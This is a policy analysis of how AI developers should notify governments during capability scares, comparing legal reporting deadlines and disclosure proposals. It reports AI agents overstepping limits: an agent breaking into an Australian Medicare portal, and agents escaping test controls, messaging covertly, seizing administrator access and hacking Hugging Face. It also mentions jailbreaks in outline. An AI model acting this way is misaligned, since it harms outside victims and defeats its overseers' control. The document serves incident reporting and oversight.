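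The case behind that statement shows how a developer chooses whom to call when no contact has been agreed in advance. After its test model made visa applications, Anthropic told the State Department, which owned the web form, and also told the task force that the activity had stopped. When there is a victim, calling them first is a sensible rule. A jailbreak that nobody has used yet has no victim, so the developer needs a default contact.

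The task force could become the default contact, but it may not last. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window for its work (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That window closes in mid-February 2027, and developers should find out before then who would take their calls if the task force ended.

On December 3 the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which is not legally binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). None of the reported deadlines covers a duty desk or a contact list, although either would take far less time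 to set up than an audit.

### Calling the British

A developer also has to know whether it may call a foreign government. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. According to a Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Neither the companies nor the American government immediately commented on the reports.

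There was a case for the request, because a model that can break into government networks endangers any country that has not prepared, and every additional tester is another place it could leak from. But UK AISI had found a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, so delaying its work could leave both governments knowing less when a scare begins. For 17 days, a developer with an alarming result might also have wondered whether calling British officials would anger the US government. The contact agreement should specify who informs allied governments, and allow the developer to inform them directly if people in those countries are in immediate danger.

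### What developers have promised

Developers control their own side of the arrangement. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts" and give them its new safeguards to test. It said it would join the Treasury's clearinghouse and send officials its reports on attackers before publishing them.

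These promises fix one of the problems from June, when the first warning may have been delayed between companies. A researcher who submits a jailbreak at night should now be able to reach someone. But a team that monitors incoming reports is different from a duty officer who can withdraw a model. Anthropic also doesn't define "quickly" or name its government counterparts. If the government hasn't decided who they are, Anthropic can't decide that alone.

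The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) helps explain why a scare fits badly into existing channels. It separates three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange of findings and warnings, usually voluntary, in which every party both gives and receives.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. It usually goes one way, and often the law requires it.
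- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time.

A capability scare has features of mandatory reporting, voluntary sharing and incident response. Nobody has confirmed an incident, so a reporting duty may not apply. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing is better suited to near misses and false positives. But such sharing normally has no deadline, and a scare needs the speed of an incident response. The first-hour call should therefore have its own rules.

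One of those rules should address the Forum's most useful warning, that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to formal reporting duties. The developer and the lead agency could agree that an alert is neither an admission nor a formal report, and that it does not affect any legal deadline. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow duties. Its warning still applies to an unconfirmed alarm, because a developer that fears the consequences of calling at 14:05 will wait until it is sure.

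Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum is only exploring how to share such information with governments, so companies can tell each other about a finding by an agreed route, while officials may hear of it through a chief executive's chance remark.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

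Two years before Fable 5, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an official route for reporting capabilities that can serve both defence and attack. The idea comes from software security, where researchers who find a flaw privately warn the people who can fix it before they publish. Under the proposal, finders discover the capability, a coordinator receives and sorts reports, and defenders act on them.

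1. A developer, partway through training a model, finds that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. The developer reports this to a coordinator inside the government.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads a group of agencies responsible for cyber threats.
4. CISA checks the result with its own testers, is alarmed, and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer tightens security around the model.
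5. Agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in essential services and repair them.

A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves little with it, because the flaws are gone. This outcome depends on the defenders having months to work, which they get because the developer finds the capability before release and nobody else has it. In the 14:00 example, the model is public and three unexplained accounts are already using the technique, so steps two to four would have to fit into an hour.

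In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) estimate that the coordinator would cost $8 million a year, with 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock would take about five of the 15 staff, allowing for holidays.

A company may delay a call because it fears that officials will leak its secrets or use its report against it. To address this, Kraprayoon and colleagues also suggest written agreements, of a kind the Department of Homeland Security already uses, that limit what agencies may do with the information. These agreements look more valuable now because the law behind the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire in December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

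### One intake point or several

O'Brien and colleagues argue for a single intake point because whoever finds a problem may not know whom to tell. One office can also issue a standard form and spare companies from building a relationship with every agency. Executive Order 14409 gives six offices a part in designing the frontier framework: the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. If each of the accord's six signatories dealt with all six offices, they would have 36 relationships to maintain. If one office took the lead, there would be 11, six with companies and five with the other offices. In a scare, calling all six offices for five minutes each would take half the developer's hour.

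The United States already has single points of contact for other kinds of emergency. A company that spills oil or chemicals calls the National Response Center, which alerts the relevant authorities, so the company does not need to know which ones to call.

The first argument for several intake points is that a general desk may not understand a biological finding, and information can be lost at each handover, as the Norwegians' notice was. A single office can also fail completely if its telephone goes down or it receives too many trivial reports. O'Brien and colleagues cite the American tip line for child abuse material as a warning of how many reports nervous companies can produce. A single store of reports on dangerous capabilities would also be an obvious target for spies.

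The office receiving the report might also punish the caller. Kraprayoon and colleagues favoured the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, because in 2024 it already received reports on AI capabilities. But the department used export controls to shut down Fable 5, so a developer might hesitate to call. Each of the other candidate offices has drawbacks too.

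| Possible coordinator | Argument for it in 2024 | Difficulty at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Already received such reports; knows AI hardware | Its export powers make it a threatening place to call |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Expert in testing; not a regulator | Belongs to the same department, and has faced reported pressure not to publish findings |
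| CISA | Experienced in sharing warnings with companies | Had no visible place in the new task force at its launch |
| Energy Department's office for emerging technologies | Access to national laboratories and secret test facilities | Was much smaller than the others even in 2024 |

An intelligence agency could handle secret evidence most easily, but some would object to putting one in the lead. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, told Nolan's readers that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

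The two cases conflict less than they appear to. O'Brien and colleagues want one place to report and several specialised groups to respond, but they would let a company call the health department directly if it knows the right person there. For the first hour, it may be best for CISA to take the call, since it already runs a 24-hour operations centre, and for CAISI to judge the finding. CISA would bring CAISI and the NSA onto the same call so that all three hear the developer's own words. If nobody at CISA answers within five minutes, the developer should call CAISI's duty officer, and then the NSA's.

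## How fast must developers report today, and what have they done?

No American AI law requires a developer to call anyone within an hour. The shortest deadline is California's 24 hours, which applies only to an incident that puts people at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most capability scares trigger no legal deadline, because the laws mainly require reports of harm, and a scare begins before anyone knows whether harm will occur.

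### The AI rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to the Californian law, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. The deadlines below come from the Californian statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and from comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

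| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use |
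| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As above | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective steps, root cause |

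Article 73 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, sets similar deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The deadlines apply to the provider of the finished system, often a different company from the developer of the model inside it.

### The general cyber rules

Older cybersecurity laws have much shorter deadlines.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Content of the first report |
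|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, NIS2 directive | Essential and important organisations, such as energy and cloud companies | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National cyber response team or regulator | Whether the cause looks malicious and whether other countries may suffer |
| EU, DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 after noticing it | Financial regulator | What happened, when, and why it counts as major |
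| US, CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident has occurred; 24 after paying a ransom | CISA | Affected systems, flaws the attacker used, impact, any known attacker |
| China, 2025 reporting measures | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | System, time, type, severity, impact and steps taken; the cause can follow |

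EU countries had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024. DORA has applied since January 2025, and China's measures since November 2025. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its deadlines bind companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect. In the most serious cases in China, the regulator that receives the report has half an hour to pass it to the national authorities. American federal agencies also have a one-hour rule, so at least two large governments consider an hour long enough for a first report.

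These laws require the organisation that suffers the incident to report it. If a developer's model breaks into a bank, the bank has to report the break-in, even though it may not know that the intruder was an AI model or whose model it was. The developer has that information but usually has no duty under the cyber rules to share it.

### Scares that no deadline covers

Under California's SB 53, a capability alone does not trigger a report, although the legislature was worried about "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in the statute require harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.

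The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. This provision could cover some incidents with AI agents, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks.

In the 14:00 example, the developer has a confirmed jailbreak, working exploits and three unexplained accounts by 15:00, but none of the AI rules clearly requires it to report an incident. Suppose it learns at 15:30 that one of the accounts belongs to someone who has used an exploit to break into a hospital group. In Europe it would probably have five days to report, or two if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospitals. In California it might still have no duty to report. Its law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50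 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law's cyber category covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here the attacker provided that oversight by asking for the exploit and running it.

SB 53 also sets its own baseline. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). So a developer can point to a textbook or a website but not to a competitor's chatbot. Anthropic's main argument in June 2026, that other companies' models could find the same flaws, would not fit this exclusion. Ruling out comparisons with other models seems sensible for a reporting law, given the problem of moving baselines.

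Two slower reporting channels cover capabilities that have not harmed anyone, but neither would help an official on the day of a scare. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The EU code asks companies to update the safety report they file for each model if something materially undermines their case for accepting its risks, as a serious jailbreak could.

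California's Office of Emergency Services must submit its first annual report on critical safety incidents to the legislature by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's list of agency reports. Because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow, a low number in that report would be weak evidence of how many dangerous findings developers had made.

### What developers have promised in their safety policies

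In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found two companies that had promised to tell officials about a capability before it hurt anyone. Anthropic's policy said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard, which it applied to less dangerous models. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

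Anthropic's promise was firmer than Google DeepMind's because its trigger was a classification the company had to make anyway. Google DeepMind's wording leaves the company to judge whether the risk is material, whether it is unmitigated and whether telling anyone would help. But Anthropic's notice comes only once per model, so it doesn't cover a safeguard that fails three days after launch. Anthropic's July 2026 promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks covers such failures but sets no deadline in hours.

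The institute found no promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI to notify governments. The Chinese developer Z.ai described the most specific arrangements. In a survey, it reported having a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a "24-hour communication protocol" with government contacts for each type of risk. "24-hour" could mean a line that somebody always answers or a deadline of one day.

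OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework commits the company to report incidents to authorities "within the required deadlines" and to consider whether other outreach is advisable. It sets no deadline of its own, so where the law sets none, officials can hold OpenAI only to considering whether to contact them. The framework also describes the company gathering information for the report from its investigation and repair work, which suits a thorough report but not an early warning.

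### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

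| Stage | Dates (Australian Eastern time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | August 12 at the latest to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody reading it | September 10, 2:42am, to September 11, 2:12pm | 35.5 hours |
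| From the email to the prime minister's office and national cyber officials learning of it | September 10 to 19 | 9 days |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to June 18. The break-in happened between 4am and 5am on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States, so the two dates are compatible.

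OpenAI found the breach while looking back over billions of training and test runs, which explains the first delay but also means that nobody noticed at the time. The second delay is much harder to excuse, because the security team had documented the incident by August 12 and a first alert needs little more than the name of the portal, the date and a telephone number. Had they applied, the state and European deadlines of 3, 5 and 15 days for reporting a cybersecurity breach or safety incident would all have passed before September.

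The email went to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had "identified", then said the model had read program files and settings and created a test file on the server. It offered a briefing and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records. Staff handled the email as a tip. They checked the inbox once a day, began validating the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on September 15. They would probably have responded faster to a telephone call that opened with "our agent broke into your system".

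Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He was right about OpenAI, but his own government took nine days to pass the news from one agency to his office, a delay that tighter deadlines for developers would not have shortened.

In late September OpenAI said that its agents had also gained unauthorised access that summer to US government websites at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). The agencies said no private data was exposed.

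### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was much quicker to tell Hugging Face once it understood what had happened, but it took too long to reach that understanding. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates in universal time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team noticed an agent using a hidden message board, and forbidden internet access | The report describes no wider alarm |
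| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of a software store that the tests relied on | Took the store offline, fixed it, told its maker on July 6 and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nothing yet: agents were breaking into Hugging Face | – |
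| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A new alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | – | Told the public |

Law enforcement first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that the company had reported the attack, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not then know who was responsible. OpenAI's chronology of technical events gives no time for any report to a government. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI did not notice the hacking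 until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew. That fits OpenAI's own dates, since by then it had seen its agents misbehave several times but had not discovered that they had broken into another company.

OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of agents messaging one another.

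Applying the reporting rules to this case gives an uncomfortable result. The last column counts from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection.

| Rule | Would it have applied to OpenAI? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | No, because it was not yet in force | July 23 |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach; less clearly for the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking | July 25 |
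| California | Only if evading the test's controls counted as deceiving the developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | August 4 |
| General cyber rules | Any duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen on Hugging Face | – |

The public announcement on July 21 came before all of these dates. A developer can therefore meet all the deadlines without warning the victim, because the deadlines are counted from when the developer understands the incident.

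On July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had seized administrator control of an internal system. Counted from that day, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have expired on July 8 and a five-day deadline on July 10, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A report would have helped only if someone had acted on it, perhaps by asking why the tests were restarting so soon. But it would at least have let people with no stake in finishing the tests consider that question.

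### Incidents that fit no category

In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been active on a German wiki. The EU code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says an agent-filled wiki "fits neither category cleanly". The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing.

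According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face incident as a security incident, which called for prompt disclosure, and the wiki incident as another example of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. It was used to covering misalignment in research papers and safety notes. That distinction made sense while misaligned models did their damage inside a test, but it fails once they act on other people's computers, because the owners are affected whichever team at OpenAI handles the incident.

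On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of concerning behaviour (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws so far "wouldn't actually cover these events" and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. He wants legislators to expand the laws, and the Medicare email, sent only days before the framework appeared, is a fair reason to do so.

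### Would shorter deadlines help?

The first argument for faster reporting is how quickly an incident can unfold. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a report filed at a 24-hour deadline would have come too late to interrupt them. On July 19, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI less than three hours after the alert, while the tests were still running.

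Early reports also let someone combine evidence that different organisations hold. By July 16 Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI knew that its agents had been breaking out of their controls but not where they had gone. If both had reported to the same office, an analyst there might have seen the connection before July 20, which neither company could easily have done alone.

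However, early reports are often wrong. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted, which datasets it affected and what part third parties had played. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* likewise concludes from the gradual release of details that the companies lacked a complete picture at first. Writing reports can also take engineers away from stopping the attack.

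A short deadline can also make the first report defensive. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and false or misleading statements count as violations, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A lawyer who has an hour to review a statement that could lead to a fine if it is wrong will cut almost everything from it. If the deadline runs from "discovery", the lawyer may also prefer that nobody write down the word "incident" until the investigation is over.

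Reporting in stages, with an unconfirmed alert first and a fuller account later, answers most of these objections. NIS2, DORA and China's measures work this way. Under the EU code, developers send updates every four weeks until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days after that. California lets developers amend a report. Dubach lists Hugging Face's corrections but still thinks its first notice had the right level of certainty, because the company described the known damage and said it was still assessing the rest.

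Reporting in stages works only if the sender faces no consequences for an honest mistake in the first message. The EU code partly provides this protection through its principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Lawmakers could also exempt statements marked as unconfirmed from penalties, while keeping the fines for concealment.

Staged reports do not help developers recognize an incident, and failure to recognize one did the most damage in July. An on-call engineer cannot be expected to judge whether an odd alert shows "a materially higher catastrophic risk". The trigger for a report should be something the engineer can see: an agent has reached the internet from a sealed test, created an administrator account or entered someone else's computer. For a jailbreak, the trigger could be an exploit that runs.

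OpenAI is developing internal triggers of this sort, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. These determine who inside the company hears about an alert. Adding a call to officials for the most serious alerts would, in principle, be a small change. It would produce false alarms, though, and officials would have to accept many of them without punishing the caller. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have called about Hugging Face's eventual attackers on July 5, when OpenAI was the only victim.

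## Why should officials believe the developer's account?

In the first hour of a capability scare, officials have to rely on a company that may lose a product if they believe the worst. They cannot ignore its account, because nobody else has the logs, but they can ask whether the company would have said the same thing if the hazard were real.

In the earlier hypothetical case, officials put the probability of a real hazard at 5% and should close access if it is above 2.5%. Suppose the developer assures them that the jailbreak is harmless. If it would give that assurance 95% of the time when there is no hazard, and 60% of the time when there is one, through error or concealment, the assurance lowers the probability only to 3.2%, and officials should still close access. If they can check the account well enough that they would accept a false assurance in only 10% of cases where the hazard is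 real, the probability falls to about 0.6%, and they can leave the model running.

### Reasons to play a hazard down

The most obvious reason to doubt a developer's account is that the developer stands to lose revenue. Since June 2026, every developer has known that one report can get a model pulled from the market in an evening.

A developer may also avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help somebody prove negligence, as legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2024. By that logic, a company is safer ignoring a jailbreak report than answering it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Legal caution and a neglected inbox would explain this equally well, but either way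 the company had a serious warning that it could have denied knowing about.

A legal duty to disclose test results can make a developer's account less reliable. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer under such a duty may choose to test less rigorously. It could then tell officials truthfully that it knows of no dangerous result. Officials should therefore ask what the developer tested as well as what it found.

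### Reasons to play one up

Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating. Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from calling their models dangerous while both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). They could present themselves as the cautious market leaders and help set the rules for their industry. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. David Sacks, the White House adviser, has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that hurt start-ups.

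Sacks's argument is strongest without the assumption that anyone is lying. A company with thousands of employees can pay for audits and a 24-hour duty desk that a rival with ten employees can't afford. Rules modelled on the large company's practices would protect it from competition even if it sincerely believed in the rules.

A warning that a model is too dangerous to release can also advertise it, because customers learn how capable the model is. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but offered it to selected organisations at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, after an initial $100 million in free credits.

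Anthropic replies that it has called for regulation for years, and OpenAI replies that it recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay would be, because pausing costs money.

Whether a developer tends to overstate or understate a danger depends on the situation. Before a restricted launch, raising alarm brings attention and carries little risk. Once a model is on sale and officials are considering withdrawing it, raising alarm may persuade them to do it. In the 14:00 example, officials should therefore worry mainly about understatement, and give extra weight to anything in the brief that hurts the developer, such as the 15% chance that one of the accounts belongs to an attacker.

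### Outside reporters and government agencies

People who report a hazard have interests too. A competitor gains customers if officials withdraw a rival's model, and a researcher's fee or reputation may depend on how severe a finding looks. An investor has reason to keep quiet, or to want a problem fixed before it grows. In June, Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, a seller of its models and a competitor, so it is hard to tell whether it had more reason to exaggerate a hazard or to play it down.

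The motive of the person who reports an exploit doesn't affect whether it works. Officials should use motives to decide how thoroughly to check a report. They should also ask the reporter some of the questions they ask the developer: who pays you, whom have you told, and did you try the same prompts on other models?

Agencies have their own interests too. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) notes that intelligence agencies are known to stockpile ways of breaking into other countries' systems. A public model that helps everyone find and repair flaws would make some of that stockpile useless. An agency might therefore prefer to keep such a model restricted for reasons unrelated to any jailbreak. No published account shows that this influenced the order against Fable 5.

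Different parts of one department can also want different things. In April the NSA was using Mythos Preview while the Defense Department, which oversees it, insisted that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). An official who has ordered a shutdown also has a personal reason to keep believing it was necessary.

### The Mythos Preview briefings of April 2026

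Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that, before releasing the model to anyone outside, the company had briefed senior officials across the government on what it could do in both attack and defence. The official said the company had also talked with CISA and CAISI. About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI security by phone with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

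On launch day, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions. Heise online reports that the government also asked banks with access to Mythos to search for vulnerabilities with it. Three days later, the Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks about the same risk.

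Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Officials had little evidence specific to banks. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a financial institution, although one browser flaw could have let a hostile website read data from a victim's bank. Warning banks was still reasonable, because they use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, and telling them to take care is far less disruptive than closing a model.

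The government was less prepared to check what it had heard. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, but CISA still had no access to it two weeks after the launch, according to sources in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce. It got full access only around June, and the White House cyber office had still not set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One (2026). Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, argued in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that meetings with industry are usually a waste of time unless agencies have staff to act on them.

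Anthropic's central claim was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify, because software makers had not yet repaired over 99% of the flaws and describing them would help attackers. As a partial check, outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. But Anthropic paid the contractors and sent them the bugs that looked most severe, so the sample may not represent the thousands that nobody had reviewed. Firmer evidence comes from the flaws that have been repaired, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and three in the video software FFmpeg.

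The UK's AI Security Institute describes its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

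These results confirmed that the model was a real advance. But the banks most needed to know whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, as a large bank's should be. UK AISI could not say, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control network.

That reassurance lasted only until May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate one in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The corporate result was up from 3 of 10, but with so few attempts the rise could be chance. The industrial result is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed that simulation before.

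Two months after he warned the banks, Bessent was among the officials who rejected Anthropic's reassurances about Fable 5. The two positions were consistent because anyone who believed Anthropic's account of how powerful the underlying model was had good reason to demand proof that its safeguards were holding.

### What makes an account checkable

A developer can offer officials six kinds of evidence, most of which need preparation.

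| Evidence | Usable within an hour? | Cost in secrecy | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and raw logs | Prompts, yes; logs, a sample | Spreads a working jailbreak and exposes customers' conversations | Privacy law and customer contracts |
| Live demonstration | Yes | Low if officials only watch | Low |
| Standing access for government testers | Yes, if already set up | One more place the model could leak from | Low, if both sides agreed terms beforehand |
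| Independent evaluator on call | Yes, for a quick check | Low, under a confidentiality agreement | The evaluator's notes could become evidence in court |
| Recorded dissent from staff | Yes | Very low | High, because it proves the company knew of a doubt |
| Record of past statements | Yes, if somebody has kept one | Low | Puts past errors in writing |

If the developer shares the prompts that produced the behaviour, CAISI can reproduce it in minutes. Logs are harder to share because American law generally restricts what online services may give the government from users' messages without a legal order. The law makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but an unconfirmed scare may not qualify. The developer could instead let an official watch it search the logs by secure video and choose some of the search terms.

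The developer can also commit to the contents of its logs without revealing them. Carlini and colleagues did this for undisclosed flaws. They published a hash of each document, a short code computed from its contents, and promised to publish the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Nobody can practically recover a document from its hash, but changing a single letter of the document changes the hash. In the 14:00 example, the developer could send officials a hash of its saved logs at 14:05, and investigators could later confirm that nobody had altered the logs since.

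A hash shows only that a record existed by a certain time. It does not prove that the logs were complete or that the company reported promptly, since the company may have known earlier. The encryption findings of December 2026 raise that problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the discovery dates.

A live demonstration of a jailbreak is persuasive, sometimes more than it should be. In April, members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary". Representative Andy Ogles was struck by how much of it was "readily off the shelf". That availability made the danger seem greater, but it could also mean that restricting any one model would achieve little.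 Officials can learn more from a demonstration if they choose the targets and see a rival model attempt the same ones.

Standing access to the model is the best quick check on the developer's account, because officials can use it without the developer's help. CISA's experience in April shows the difference between hearing about a model and being able to test it. Testers also need a version without safeguards.

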